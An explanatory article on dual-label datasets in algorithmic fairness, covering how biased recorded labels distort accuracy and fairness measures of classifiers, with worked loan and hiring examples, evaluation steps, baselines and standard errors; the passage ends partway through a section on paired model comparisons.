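# Dual-label datasets for measuring accuracy when recorded labels are biased

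## Recorded labels and the labels people should have received

A dual-label dataset is a table of cases, such as loan applicants or students, in which every case has two answers to the same yes-or-no question. One answer comes from the historical record and may reflect prejudice against a group, while the other comes from a source that researchers have better reason to trust. Researchers in algorithmic fairness, the part of machine learning concerned with discrimination by automated decision systems, train a model on the recorded answers and then check its predictions against the more trusted ones. A bank or an employer usually has only the recorded answers.

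*Targeted Approaches Against Discrimination*, a doctoral thesis (Lenders, 2024), uses a loan example to show why one label per person is not enough. A woman with a job asks a bank for a loan of 10,000, and the bank turns her down. Model A also predicts "no loan" for her, while model B predicts "loan". Judged by the bank's decision, model A is right. But the banker may have refused her because she is a woman. If she would have repaid the loan, model B is right, and it is also fairer because it corrects the banker's error. The thesis's table shows only a question mark for the decision she deserved. The bank's data cannot supply the answer, because a bank that refuses a loan never finds out whether the applicant would have repaid it.

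### Classifiers, labels, training and testing

Both models in the example are classifiers: programs that sort cases into classes, here "loan" and "no loan". A bank that wants one starts from a table of past applicants, one row per person. Most columns hold features, such as age, occupation and credit history. One column holds the label, the outcome that the classifier should learn to predict, with 1 for the favourable outcome and 0 for the unfavourable one. A learning algorithm looks for statistical patterns that connect the features to the label. The result is a classifier that can take the features of a new applicant and return a prediction. (Many classifiers first compute a score between 0 and 1, and turn it into a yes or a no by means of a threshold.)

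Developers split the table into a training set and a test set so they can check how well the classifier works on people who were not in the training data. The algorithm learns only from the training set. The developers then compare the classifier's predictions for the test set with the labels there. Accuracy is the share of test cases in which the prediction matches the label.

This procedure works well when the labels are correct. When they are not, splitting the table does not help, because both parts come from the same history. Wick, Panda and Tristan pointed out in *Unlocking Fairness* (2019) that the test set normally has the same label bias as the training set. For example, if a banker was harder on women, the labels in both sets reflect that bias.

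### Recorded, ideal and reference labels

The recorded label, $Y$, is the one in the historical data, such as a bank's refusal of a loan. The ideal label, $Z^*$, is the one the case would have received without bias, and nobody observes it with certainty. *The Illusion of Fairness* (Sariola, Button and colleagues, 2026) makes this point about hiring, where researchers can see which applicants got an interview but not which would have got one if employers had not discriminated.

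The reference label, $Z$, is the second label in a dual-label dataset. Researchers treat it as unbiased and use it for scoring, but mostly acknowledge that it only stands in for the ideal label, $Z^*$. Defrance, Buyl and De Bie (2024), in *ABCFair*, describe their second labels as "less biased" and explain that they write "unbiased" only to distinguish them from the first. Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026), in *Mitigating Label Bias with Interpretable Rubric Embeddings*, treat admissions officers' scores for 1,112 applicants to a master's program as the truth, while conceding that the scores may contain noise or bias. This is reasonable because they need a fixed reference to compare models, but a model that beats another on $Z$ also beats it on $Z^*$ only if the two labels are close enough.

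Recorded accuracy is the share of cases in which the prediction equals $Y$, and unbiased accuracy is the share in which it equals $Z$. For the refused woman, Model A does better on recorded accuracy, but Model B would do better on unbiased accuracy if there were a reference label showing that she would repay.

Researchers also differ on which label a person should have received. In the loan example, Lenders asks what the woman would have done with the money. Wick and colleagues ask what a hiring process would have decided without the influence of race, age or gender. An impartial loan officer still refuses some people who would have repaid, so the impartial decision and the true outcome may differ for the same applicant. In hiring, the outcome itself is vague because "success" in a job has no single meaning, as Isley and colleagues note.

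(The symbols vary between papers. Isley and colleagues, for example, write $Y$ for the label they trust and $Y'$ for the biased one.)

### Label bias, selection bias and random error

Label bias is error in the recorded label that depends on group membership. In the hiring data that Sariola and colleagues use, employers invited older applicants to interviews less often than younger ones with comparable resumes. Some of the recorded rejections of older applicants are therefore errors due to age.

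For a yes-or-no label and two groups, four probabilities are enough to describe such bias, as Adriaensen, Van Praet and colleagues (2025), in *ProbLog4Fairness*, set out: for each group, the chance that a deserved yes became a no, and the chance that a deserved no became a yes. Call these $d_a$ and $u_a$ for group $a$. Favier, Calders and colleagues (2024), in *How to be fair?*, add the assumption that the chance of a change depends only on the group and the original label, and not on anything else about the person. For people with features $x$ in group $a$, the recorded labels then follow

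$$P(Y=1 \mid x,a) = (1-d_a)\,P(Z^*=1 \mid x,a) + u_a\,P(Z^*=0 \mid x,a).$$

The first term covers people who deserved a positive label and received one, and the second covers people who received one without deserving it. Suppose that 60% of applicants from a poor neighbourhood deserve a loan, and that the bank wrongly refuses 10% of the deserving applicants but approves no undeserving ones. The record will then show loans for 54% of the applicants. Favier and colleagues acknowledge that the assumption is a simplification needed for the mathematics. Lenders thinks it leaves out too much, because real discrimination also depends on a person's other characteristics. For example, prejudice may seriously harm some older applicants but not others.

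Labels can be biased even when no prejudiced person assigns them. Favier and colleagues cite a health care algorithm in the United States whose developers used the cost of care as the label for how ill a patient was. Hospitals and insurers had historically spent less on black patients than on white patients with the same needs, so black patients were on average sicker than white patients whom the algorithm placed at the same level of risk. The costs may all have been recorded correctly, but the algorithm should have predicted illness rather than cost.

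Selection bias affects which cases enter the data rather than how they are labelled. As Isley and colleagues observe, a firm that wants to predict job performance has performance records only for the people it hired. Those records could all be accurate and still be misleading. If the firm had demanded more of women than of men, for instance, the women it hired would be unusually strong, and nobody could tell from their records how women in general would have performed. In Favier and colleagues' formal version, the chance that a case stays in the data depends on its group and its label, which multiplies the odds of a positive label by a constant that differs between groups. A second label can correct errors in the recorded cases, but the selection bias remains because the excluded cases are still missing.

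Random error produces wrong labels without favouring any group, as when a recruiter now and then clicks the wrong box, equally often for men and women. Adriaensen and colleagues separate random error from label bias in a model of loan decisions, where one rule rejects 21% of the creditworthy applicants from poor neighbourhoods and another reverses decisions at random for everybody. Both rules involve chance, but the first is label bias because its error rate depends on where the applicant lives. The distinction matters in practice because Friedler, Scheidegger and Venkatasubramanian (2016) argue in *On the (im)possibility of fairness* that ordinary methods for learning from noisy data can deal with random error, but they don't claim the same for error that differs between groups.

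### How researchers measure unequal treatment

Accuracy combines all mistakes into one number, but fairness researchers usually need to know which mistakes a classifier makes, and about whom. The true positive rate is the share of people with a positive label whom the classifier marks positive. The false positive rate is the share of people with a negative label whom it marks positive. In hiring, a false positive is an applicant who got an interview but should not have.

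Two definitions of fairness are common. Demographic parity requires equal rates of positive predictions across groups. Equalized odds requires equal true positive rates and equal false positive rates across groups. A weaker condition, which requires only equal true positive rates, is usually called equal opportunity, though Lenders uses that name for equal false positive rates. A fairness intervention is any change to a model's data, training or output meant to reduce bias against a group, and many interventions work by bringing the model closer to satisfying one of these definitions.

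Four more loan applicants from Lenders, again with a model A and a model B, show how the definitions behave.

| Applicant | Bank's decision | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Woman, 10,000, no defaults | No loan | No loan | Loan |
| 2. Woman, 40,000, past defaults | No loan | Loan | Loan |
| 3. Man, 30,000, history unknown | No loan | No loan | Loan |
| 4. Man, 12,000, no defaults | Loan | Loan | Loan |

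Model A gives loans to half of the women and half of the men, so it satisfies demographic parity. It does not satisfy equalized odds when measured against the bank's decisions. The bank refused both women and Model A approves one of them (applicant 2), so the model's false positive rate is 50% for women, compared with 0% for men. Its true positive rate for women is undefined because the bank approved no women.

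If applicant 1 would have repaid, her label should be positive. With that correction, applicant 2 is the only woman with a negative label, and model A's false positive rate for women rises to 100%. The true positive rate for women, which was undefined before, is now 0%, compared with 100% for men. These rates change even though model A does not, because equalized odds depends on the labels, and any bias in them affects the measurement. Demographic parity doesn't change because it uses only the predictions.

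That makes demographic parity look like the safer choice when labels are suspect, but it has a serious flaw, because a model can satisfy it while favoring the wrong individuals. Model A does so by lending to the woman with past defaults and refusing the one without. *A Confidence-Based Approach for Balancing Fairness and Accuracy* (Fish, Kun and Lelkes, 2016) compares this kind of outcome to closing a gender wage gap by giving raises to a random group of women, which evens out the averages but may give the money to the wrong people. To see whether an intervention has helped the right individuals, researchers need a trustworthy label for each person, which the reference label is supposed to provide.

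### The "we're all equal" assumption

Demographic parity is most attractive as a target if the groups would have the same rate of positive labels without bias. This is the "we're all equal" assumption. The name comes from Friedler and colleagues, who stated it as an axiom about the qualities a decision-maker would ideally use. For example, a college might care about grit but have to estimate it from a survey. The axiom holds that such qualities have almost the same distribution in every group, even if survey scores differ. Wick and colleagues apply the assumption to labels by making the unbiased label statistically independent of group membership.

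Friedler and colleagues allow two readings of the assumption that groups are alike. On the first, the groups are in fact alike. On the second, they differ for reasons outside anyone's control, such as the quality of the local school, but the decision should be made as if they were alike. The mathematics is the same for both readings, but they differ in what evidence could count against them. A gap between groups in a trustworthy second label counts against the first reading, while someone who holds the second can accept the gap and still refuse to act on it.

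The assumption matters to arguments about accuracy because, if two groups have the same ideal rate of positive labels and a model gives them different rates, the model must be wrong about at least one group. Wick and colleagues infer that making the model fairer could also make it more accurate. They add that it might not, since a classifier that guesses at random also treats the groups equally. Lenders doubts that the assumption often holds, because in real life a person's age or sex may well be correlated with their job or education. Favier and colleagues use the phrase "We're All Equal" for a different assumption, that people with the same features have the same chance of a positive label whatever their group. Under that assumption, the groups' overall rates can still differ widely.

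### From simulated labels to "dual label" datasets

Fish and colleagues were among the first to encounter the scoring problem. They wrote that they could not evaluate their classifiers against an unbiased ground truth because they had only biased data. Instead, they flipped some labels at random in an artificial protected group and tested whether a classifier could recover the original labels.

Two papers from 2019 explicitly distinguished recorded labels from unbiased ones. In *Identifying and Correcting Label Bias in Machine Learning*, Jiang and Nachum (2019) assumed that an unknown, unbiased labelling function underlies the biased data, and tried to recover it. Wick and colleagues complained that researchers acknowledge label bias when designing fair models but forget it when evaluating them. They used simulation to give each case both an observed label $y$ and an unbiased label $z$.

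In a short 2022 paper, *A New Benchmarking Dataset for Fair ML*, Lenders and Calders of the University of Antwerp presented a dataset that pairs students' exam results with other people's guesses about how the students had done. The full study followed in 2023. Lenders describes the dataset as, to the best of her knowledge, the first realistic one with both a fair and a biased version of its labels.

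The term "dual label" came a year later, when Defrance and colleagues applied it to the student data in a comparison of ten fairness interventions. They also warned that such datasets are rare and often small. Others have since adopted both the term and the method. For example, *Talking Trees* (2025), a paper on building decision trees with language models, trains on the guesses about the students and scores against the exam results.

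## How biased labels distort a model's accuracy score

A model's recorded accuracy rises when it repeats an error in the recorded labels and falls when it gets that case right. The size of the distortion depends on how many errors the labels contain and how many of them the model repeats. For yes-or-no labels, this relationship is exact and can be derived in a few lines of algebra.

### The gap between the two accuracies

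Write $\hat{Y}$ for the model's prediction and $d = P(Y \neq Z)$ for the share of cases in which the recorded and reference labels differ. (This $d$ has no subscript. It counts errors in both directions and in all groups, whereas $d_a$ was the chance that a deserved yes became a no in group $a$.)

When the two labels agree, the prediction matches both or neither, so the case adds the same amount to both accuracies. When they differ, the prediction must match exactly one of them, because there are only two possible answers. Either the model repeats the error and matches $Y$, or it corrects the error and matches $Z$. Let $c = P(\hat{Y} \neq Y \text{ and } Y \neq Z)$ be the share of cases in which the model corrects an error. It then repeats an error in a share $d - c$. To get from recorded accuracy to unbiased accuracy, subtract the repeated errors and add the corrected ones:

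$$P(\hat{Y}=Z) = P(\hat{Y}=Y) - (d-c) + c = P(\hat{Y}=Y) - d + 2c.$$

(With three or more possible labels this fails, because a prediction can miss both.)

Since $c$ lies between 0 and $d$, the two accuracies differ by at most $d$. If 10% of the recorded labels are wrong, a model with a recorded accuracy of 85% has an unbiased accuracy between 75% and 95%. The range is narrower for models that agree closely with the record, because they can correct few of its errors. A model with a recorded accuracy of 97% disagrees with the record in only 3% of cases, so its unbiased accuracy is at most 97 − 10 + 6 = 93%. A perfect model corrects every error, so $c = d$ and its recorded accuracy is only $1 - d$, or 90%. A model with an unbiased accuracy of 80% can also have a recorded accuracy of 90%.

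The same formula shows when recorded accuracy ranks two models in the wrong order. The term $d$ is the same for both models, so it cancels, and the difference in unbiased accuracy is the difference in recorded accuracy plus twice the difference in $c$. A model that trails by 4 points in recorded accuracy is therefore the better one if it corrects label errors in more than an additional 2% of cases. A lead in recorded accuracy guarantees that a model is better only if the lead exceeds $2d$, which is 20 points when 10% of the labels are wrong. In *A Probabilistic Approach to Fairness under Label Bias*, Anchlia and Choi (2023) simulated data with known hidden labels and compared four models whose recorded accuracies were within three points of each other. The model with the lowest recorded accuracy, 61.3%, had the highest accuracy on the hidden labels, 72.1%.

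This analysis uses the reference label $Z$ as the standard. If $Z$ is sometimes wrong, the same bound also applies between $Z$ and the ideal label $Z^*$.

### Random error keeps models in order

Suppose each recorded label flips with probability $e$, independently of everything else. Then $d = e$, and flipped labels are just as common among the cases the model gets right as among those it gets wrong. The share of corrected errors is therefore $c = e \cdot P(\hat{Y}=Z)$. Substituting this and rearranging gives

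$$P(\hat{Y}=Y) = e + (1-2e)\,P(\hat{Y}=Z).$$

With $e = 10\%$, a model with an unbiased accuracy of 90% has a recorded accuracy of 82%, and a model with 80% has 74%. The gap between them shrinks from 10 points to 8, but the better model still ranks first, as it does for any $e$ below one half. At exactly one half, every model scores 50%, and above one half the ranking reverses.

Toner and Storkey (2024), in *Noisy Early Stopping for Noisy Labels*, derived a version of this formula for any number of classes and tested it on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. They replaced 36% of the labels with other digits at random, trained a neural network on the result, and measured its accuracy on noisy and clean labels after each pass through the data. Plotted against each other, the two accuracies lay almost exactly on the line the formula predicts.

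Random error shrinks accuracy gaps, so they take more test cases to detect. *Evaluating Classifiers by Means of Test Data with Noisy Labels* (Lam and Stork, 2003) calculates how many noisy test cases are as informative as one correctly labelled case, and finds the number surprisingly low at realistic error rates. For a model with 90% unbiased accuracy and a known label error rate of 10%, the usual variance formula gives about 2.6 noisy cases per clean case. A developer whose labels contain only random error can therefore mostly fix the problem by collecting more data.

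*Robustness of Accuracy Metric and its Inspirations in Learning with Noisy Labels* (Chen, Ye and colleagues, 2020) defends the use of noisy test labels under a weaker condition, in which the chance of an error can depend on the true label. A deserved yes might then be recorded wrongly more often than a deserved no. If a perfect classifier exists and each true label is recorded correctly more often than it is recorded as any other label, the perfect classifier still has the highest possible recorded accuracy, $1 - d$. Recorded accuracy can still rank imperfect models in the wrong order, but a model whose recorded accuracy is close enough to $1 - d$ must also be close to perfect.

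The proof assumes that label errors are unrelated to the features among examples with the same true label. Label bias generally breaks this assumption. If a firm wrongly rejects qualified women more often than qualified men, any feature that differs between those two groups also helps predict which labels are wrong.

### Errors that depend on the group

With two labels, even a small departure from random error can change which model scores best. Take applicants with identical features, a share $p$ of whom deserve a yes. The most accurate prediction for them is yes when $p$ is above one half. The same prediction scores best against the recorded labels at every value of $p$ only if the recorded share of yeses also crosses one half at $p = 1/2$, which requires deserved yeses and deserved nos to be flipped equally often. Toner and Storkey prove more generally that only uniform, symmetric error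 that leaves the most likely label in place preserves the best model for every possible set of models and every distribution of data.

How badly the ranking suffers depends on whether the model tends to be right in the same places where the record is wrong. Let $K$ be 1 when the prediction equals $Z$ and 0 otherwise, and let $F$ be 1 when the recorded label is wrong and 0 otherwise. The formula for the two accuracies then becomes

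$$P(\hat{Y}=Y) = d + (1-2d)\,P(\hat{Y}=Z) - 2\,\mathrm{Cov}(K,F).$$

The first two terms are the random-error formula. The covariance is zero if the model is equally accurate on correctly and incorrectly labelled cases. It is negative for a model that has learned the bias, because that model errs mostly where the recorded label is wrong. A negative covariance raises the model's recorded accuracy. Toner and Storkey derive a similar covariance term for symmetric label error whose rate varies with the features. They doubt that a model trained on label errors can stay uncorrelated with them.

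*More Data Can Lead Us Astray* (Li, De-Arteaga and Saar-Tsechansky, 2022) defines label bias as a difference between groups in how often the recorded label equals the ideal one. This captures many cases, but it leaves out the direction of the errors, which also matters. A firm that wrongly refuses 10% of the applicants in one group and wrongly accepts 10% in the other would count as unbiased.

### An example with 100 applicants

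A firm has 50 applicants from group A and 50 from group B, and 25 in each group are qualified. It accepts all 25 qualified applicants from group A but only 15 from group B, and it rejects every unqualified applicant. Ten of the 100 recorded labels are therefore wrong, all of them for qualified applicants from group B.

We can compare three models. The copying model reproduces every decision the firm made. The correcting model accepts the ten wrongly refused applicants and otherwise agrees with the firm. The equalizing model also accepts ten more people from group B, to match group A's acceptance rate, but picks them at random from the 35 whom the firm refused. Only 10 of those 35 are qualified, so on average it picks about 2.9 qualified applicants and 7.1 unqualified ones.

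| Model | Recorded accuracy | Unbiased accuracy | Acceptance rate, A | Acceptance rate, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copying | 100% | 90% | 50% | 30% |
| Correcting | 90% | 100% | 50% | 50% |
| Equalizing | 90% | about 85.7% on average | 50% | 50% |

The formula gives 90 − 10 + 2 × 2.86, or 85.7%. The correcting model is actually ten points more accurate than the copying model, while the equalizing model is about four points less accurate and accepts seven unqualified people. A developer who has only the firm's decisions would see no difference between the correcting and equalizing models, because they have the same recorded accuracy and both satisfy demographic parity. Both would appear to give up ten points of accuracy to equalize rates.

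If a model starts as a copy of the recorded labels and then changes some predictions, each change raises true accuracy when the recorded label was wrong and lowers it when the label was right. More than half of the changes must therefore be right for the model to be more accurate than the copy. About 29% of the equalizing model's changes are right. A drop in recorded accuracy doesn't prove that fairness reduces true accuracy, since the correcting model has the same drop, but a developer can't dismiss the drop as harmless disagreement with a biased record either.

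The copying model is realistic only if it can predict, for new applicants, which qualified members of group B the firm will refuse. This is possible if the features reveal them, for instance if all ten live in the same neighbourhood. If the firm instead refused ten of the 25 by lottery, no model could predict which ones, or on average beat the correcting model's 90% on the record.

The record could still rank imperfect models in the wrong order. Suppose one model wrongly refuses 5 qualified applicants in group A, another wrongly refuses 15 in group B, and neither makes any other mistakes. Their unbiased accuracies are 95% and 85%. On the record, the first model scores 85%, because it differs from the firm on those 5 people and on the ten lottery victims. The second will on average refuse 6 of the ten victims, as the firm did, so it differs on the other 4 and on about 9 people whom the firm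 accepted, and scores 87%. A mistake about a qualified member of group A lowers recorded accuracy by a full point, but the same mistake in group B lowers it by only a fifth of a point on average. In general the reduction is $1 - 2e$ points, where $e$ is the error rate in that part of the record, so the more often a firm has mistreated a group, the less recorded accuracy a model loses by doing the same.

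Toner and Storkey also provide the best evidence that noisy test labels can still be useful. They used noisy labels to decide when to stop training a neural network, across ten image datasets and six training objectives, with several kinds of non-random error. In 93% of these settings, the network was about as accurate on clean labels as one stopped using clean labels, or more accurate. They did not expect this, and their theory does not explain it. For decision trees, however, choosing the depth by noisy accuracy gave a clean accuracy 18% below the best available.

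The result for neural networks may not carry over well to biased hiring or lending records. The label errors in those experiments did not depend on social group, and choosing when to stop training is a narrower task than choosing between models with different fairness interventions. The method also stopped working once the most likely recorded label was no longer the most likely true label. Label bias can cause this at moderate error rates. If a firm wrongly refuses 40% of the qualified applicants in group B, an applicant with a 70% chance of being qualified has only a 42% chance of a recorded acceptance, so the most likely record is a refusal even though the applicant is probably qualified. The same is true of everyone in group B whose chance of being qualified is between 50% and about 83%.

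### The same distortion in fairness measures

Researchers who distrust accuracy often turn to fairness measures, but biased labels also distort one of these, equalized odds, as in the loan applicant example. Bakalar, Barreto and colleagues (2021) note in *Fairness On The Ground*, an account of fairness work at Facebook, that papers on such measures rarely quantify the label bias.

In the example with 100 applicants, the copying model satisfies equalized odds when measured against the firm's decisions, with a true positive rate of 100% and a false positive rate of 0% in both groups. Measured against the reference labels, its true positive rate in group B is 60%. The correcting model matches the reference labels in both groups, but measured against the firm's decisions, its false positive rate is 29% in group B and 0% in group A. An auditor who had only the firm's decisions would approve the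 copying model, which discriminates against group B, and object to the correcting model.

Anchlia and Choi give a small example of a spurious gap between groups. The example has 200 cases, each with a single yes-or-no feature, and a classifier that predicts a positive label whenever the feature is present. The table shows how many cases have positive and negative labels.

| Group | Prediction | Hidden: positive | Hidden: negative | Observed: positive | Observed: negative |
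|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | 30 | 40 | 35 | 35 |
| 1 | No | 10 | 20 | 20 | 10 |
| 0 | Yes | 30 | 10 | 20 | 20 |
| 0 | No | 10 | 50 | 20 | 40 |

On the hidden labels, which stand in for the ideal labels, the true positive rate is 30/40 = 0.75 in each group. On the observed labels, it is 35/55 = 0.64 in group 1 and 20/40 = 0.50 in group 0, so the classifier seems to miss a larger share of the deserving people in group 0.

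Group 0 has 40 positive labels in both versions, but some belong to different people. Ten cases that the classifier correctly marked positive have lost their positive label, and ten that it correctly marked negative have gained one. Comparing only the overall rates of positive labels would miss this change.

(Anchlia and Choi describe the classifier as satisfying equalized odds on the hidden labels, but their counts support only equal true positive rates. The false positive rates are 40/60 in group 1 and 10/60 in group 0.)

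Without a second label, researchers can at best estimate limits on how much biased labels distort a model's accuracy score. Fogliato, G'Sell and Chouldechova (2020), in *Fairness Evaluation in Presence of Biased Noisy Labels*, do this for COMPAS, a commercial tool that estimates whether a defendant will offend again. The data record only rearrests, and the police don't catch everyone who reoffends. For simplicity, Fogliato and colleagues first assume that the police miss some reoffending by white defendants and none by black defendants. They call this assumption implausible and show how to drop it.

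Let $\alpha$ be the share of white defendants who reoffended without being caught, and $\alpha_0$ the part of that share whom the tool rated low risk. Let $p_{10}$ and $p_{11}$ be the shares of white defendants with a rearrest whom the tool rated low and high risk. The true false negative rate, meaning the share of actual reoffenders whom the tool rated low risk, is then

$$\frac{p_{10}+\alpha_0}{p_{10}+p_{11}+\alpha}.$$

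It is lowest if the tool rated all the uncaught reoffenders high risk ($\alpha_0 = 0$), and highest if it rated all of them low risk ($\alpha_0 = \alpha$). The rearrest data alone are not enough to determine where in this range the true value lies.

The news organization ProPublica reported in 2016 that COMPAS produced more false positives and fewer false negatives for black defendants than for white defendants. A popular reply was that these gaps merely reflect different rearrest rates and might vanish if the groups reoffended equally often. Fogliato and colleagues tested this by setting $\alpha$ to 0.12, which makes the two reoffence rates equal. The gaps grew for most ways of dividing the uncaught reoffenders between the low-risk and high-risk categories.

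Distorted measures can also cause an intervention to make a model worse. *Fair Classification with Group-Dependent Label Noise* (2020) describes a case in which all labels in group A are correct, while each true negative in group B has a 70% chance of being recorded as a positive. Many recorded positives in B are then false, so even a model that is right about everyone in B seems to miss many positives. The best classifier that equalizes the recorded true positive rates has a rate of 50% in both groups. It is less accurate in group A, where the model had been right about everyone, because it removes a gap that the bad labels in group B created.

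Li and colleagues found that recorded labels could make the wrong group look disadvantaged. To approximate the ideal labels, they took census data on income and changed some women's labels from low to high income until both sexes had the same rate of high incomes. Their models were more accurate for women on the recorded labels but more accurate for men on the altered ones. A method that collects extra data for the group with lower accuracy would therefore have collected it for men if it relied on the recorded labels. They also compared five methods for choosing new training cases, and the one that looked fairest on the recorded labels was the least fair on the altered ones.

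## Scoring a model on the second label, step by step

A researcher with a dual-label dataset trains and tunes a model as if the reference labels did not exist, then uses them to score the finished model. The steps are:

1. Split the cases into a training set, a validation set for choosing between versions of the model, and a test set. Both labels of a case go into the same part.
2. Train the model on the features and recorded labels of the training set.
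3. Tune it with the recorded labels of the validation set. Tuning means choosing settings such as the size of a neural network or the strength of a fairness intervention.
4. Predict an answer for every case in the test set.
5. Compare these predictions with $Y$ to get recorded accuracy, and with $Z$ to get unbiased accuracy.
6. Repeat the comparison within each group, and report the number of cases, the rate of positive predictions, and the true and false positive rates.

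Legast, Calders and Fouss (2025), in *No evaluation without fair representation*, split their data into ten parts and use the same split for every version of the labels, so each model is scored on the same test cases twice, once against biased labels and once against fair ones. They tested eight fairness interventions on four datasets. A researcher has to compute accuracy and equalized odds with each version of the labels, but has to compute the gap in positive predictions between groups, and a measure of whether similar people get the same prediction, only once.

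Papers often reduce the results by group to one number. Defrance and colleagues use the largest relative deviation of any group's rate from the overall rate. If a model accepts 50% of all applicants but 40% of the group furthest from that rate, the violation is 0.2. This makes methods easy to rank, but it doesn't show whether an intervention raised one group's rate or lowered the other's, so the rates belong in the report too.

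### Why the reference label stays out of tuning

A bank that builds a lending model has no reference labels. If a researcher uses them to choose settings, the resulting score depends on information the bank doesn't have.

In the example with 100 applicants, a researcher who tunes on $Z$ picks the correcting model over the equalizing one and reports an unbiased accuracy of 100%. A firm that has only $Y$ can't tell the two models apart, so it can do no better than choose at random, which gives an unbiased accuracy of about 93% on average.

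Reference labels can leak through any choice the researcher makes after seeing them, including when to stop training, where to set the threshold, and which of several interventions to write about. Some interventions also need labels to adjust a finished model's predictions, for example to equalize true positive rates, and those should be recorded labels too.

Tuning on the reference labels of the test set itself adds a further error, because the winning model is partly the luckiest one. If ten equally good models had independent scores with a standard error of 4 points, the best of them would on average look about 6 points better than it is. (Models trained on the same data make similar mistakes, so the real effect is usually smaller.)

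Defrance and colleagues avoid the leak by choosing the network's size, learning rate and training time on the validation set with no fairness method applied. They keep those settings for all ten methods, which may disadvantage some, since the settings suit the unmodified model. They report each method at several strengths instead of picking one. Legast and colleagues mostly use a software library's default settings.

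A researcher can report a curve over several strengths, but should not present the best point on $Z$ as what the method achieves. A bank needs a rule for choosing the strength that uses only recorded labels. It could, for instance, set a limit on the gap in positive predictions and take the setting with the highest recorded accuracy within that limit. Defrance and colleagues use a rule of this kind for datasets that have only one label. A researcher with two labels could apply the rule to $Y$ and then score the chosen model on $Z$. How well a method would do with ideal settings can still be interesting, but the results should report it separately.

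### Four models for comparison

An unbiased accuracy of 80% means little by itself. Four other models help to interpret it.

The upper baseline is the same learning algorithm trained on $Z$ instead of $Y$. It shows how well the available features predict the reference label when the training labels are reliable. If its accuracy is only 82%, an intervention with 80% accuracy has little room to improve. The name is slightly misleading, because an intervention can beat the upper baseline when training data are scarce and the intervention relies on a correct assumption about the groups.

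The lower baseline is the algorithm trained on $Y$ with no intervention, which is what a bank would get by default. An intervention's effect is its score minus the lower baseline's score. If the lower baseline scores 74% and the upper baseline 82%, an intervention that scores 80% has closed three quarters of the gap. An intervention can also score below the lower baseline, which means it has made the model less accurate.

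A perfect copy of $Y$, like the copying model in the example with 100 applicants, has an unbiased accuracy of $1-d$, where $d$ is the share of cases in which the labels differ. Nobody can deploy such a model, because new applicants have no recorded label yet, but its accuracy equals that of the people who made the original decisions. A model that scores above $1-d$ is more accurate than the decisions it learned from. This can happen even without an intervention, because a model trained on the decisions of many loan officers averages out some of their individual errors.

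The constant prediction gives everybody the same answer. In one of the student datasets that Legast and colleagues use, 84.6% of students passed, so predicting "pass" for everyone is 84.6% accurate. It also satisfies both demographic parity and equalized odds. An intervention that scores 83% on those students with no gap between groups is less accurate than this baseline and no fairer by either measure, though it may look impressive on its own.

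### When more positive predictions raise accuracy

A model trained on harsh decisions will usually predict too few positives. An intervention that adds positives can raise unbiased accuracy, even if it picks them at random. Reversing refusals at random raises it on average whenever more than half of the refused people should have been accepted.

Suppose 850 of 1,000 applicants deserve a loan. A model accepts 650, of whom 600 deserve one, and refuses 350, of whom 250 deserve one. The table compares this model with three ways of accepting more people. In the third row, the bank lowers the threshold and also accepts the 200 highest-scoring applicants it had refused, 175 of whom deserve a loan.

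| Version | Accepted | Unbiased accuracy | True positive rate | False positive rate | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 650 | 70.0% | 70.6% | 33.3% | 68.6% |
| 200 random refusals reversed | 850 | 78.6% | 87.4% | 71.4% | 58.0% |
| Threshold lowered | 850 | 85.0% | 91.2% | 50.0% | 70.6% |
| Everyone accepted | 1,000 | 85.0% | 100% | 100% | 50.0% |

Random reversals add almost nine points of accuracy without judging any applicant, but they can be detected with balanced accuracy. This is the average of the true positive rate and the true negative rate (one minus the false positive rate), so deserving and undeserving applicants get equal weight as groups, however many there are of each. A constant prediction always scores 50%. *Balanced Accuracy* (2025), a paper on evaluating language models that act as judges, recommends the measure and explains it through Youden's $J$,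 the true positive rate minus the false positive rate. Balanced accuracy equals $(1+J)/2$. If a bank reverses a random share $f$ of its refusals, $J$ is multiplied by $1-f$, so balanced accuracy moves toward 50%.

Balanced accuracy can still rise without the model getting better at assessing individuals. In the third row it rises by two points because the threshold has moved, although the model's scores are unchanged. A ranking measure separates better assessment from the effect of moving the threshold. The most common is AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen deserving applicant has a higher score than a randomly chosen undeserving one, which doesn't depend on the threshold. Researchers should also compute it within each group, because adding a fixed bonus to everyone in group B changes the overall AUROC without changing the order within group B.

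AUROC is computed from scores, which puts methods designed for yes-or-no answers at a disadvantage. In one of Defrance and colleagues' census tasks, a method that sets a separate threshold for each group had an AUROC of about 70%, compared with 81% for the unmodified model, although both had an accuracy of about 79%.

Another check is to compare models that accept equally many people. The accuracy within a group can be written as

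$$P(\hat{Y}=Z) = 1 - P(Z=1) - P(\hat{Y}=1) + 2\,P(\hat{Y}=1 \text{ and } Z=1).$$

If two models accept the same share of the group, their accuracy can differ only in the last term, the share of people who were both accepted and deserving. A researcher can therefore move the lower baseline's thresholds until it accepts as many people from each group as the intervention does. Any remaining difference in accuracy comes from choosing different people. Defrance and colleagues mention an earlier benchmark, Fairea, that uses a cruder version of this idea. It reverses a model's predictions at random until the model is fair and treats the result as the worst acceptable trade-off.

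If the bank really was too harsh, accepting more people is part of the remedy. But the bank can do that by lowering its threshold, without a fairness method.

### Standard errors and paired comparisons

The standard error of an accuracy $p$ measured on $n$ independent test cases is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}.$$

The student dataset with two labels has 856 cases. With a tenth of them (86) as the test set, an accuracy of 80% has a standard error of 4.3 percentage points and a 95% interval of about ±8.5 points. Rotating the test set through all ten parts, so that the model is tested on every student once, reduces the standard error to about 1.4 points.

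Error rates by group are much less certain. If 15% of the 86 students failed, that is about 13 students, perhaps six boys and seven girls. A false positive rate of 50% among the six boys would have a standard error of about 20 percentage points.

Averaging over several random splits, as Defrance and colleagues do with five, reduces the effect of chance in splitting and training, but it does not add any students. The spread between splits is a poor guide to how much the result would change with a different sample of 856 students, so it can make a small dataset look more informative than it is.

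Comparisons between models are more precise than these figures suggest, provided both models predict the same test cases. Let $n_A$ be the number of cases that only model A gets right and $n_B$ the number that only model B gets right. All other cases cancel. The difference in accuracy is $(n_A-n_B)/n$, and its standard error is

$$\frac{1}{n}\sqrt{\,n_A+n_B-\frac{(n_A-n_B)^2}{n}}.$$

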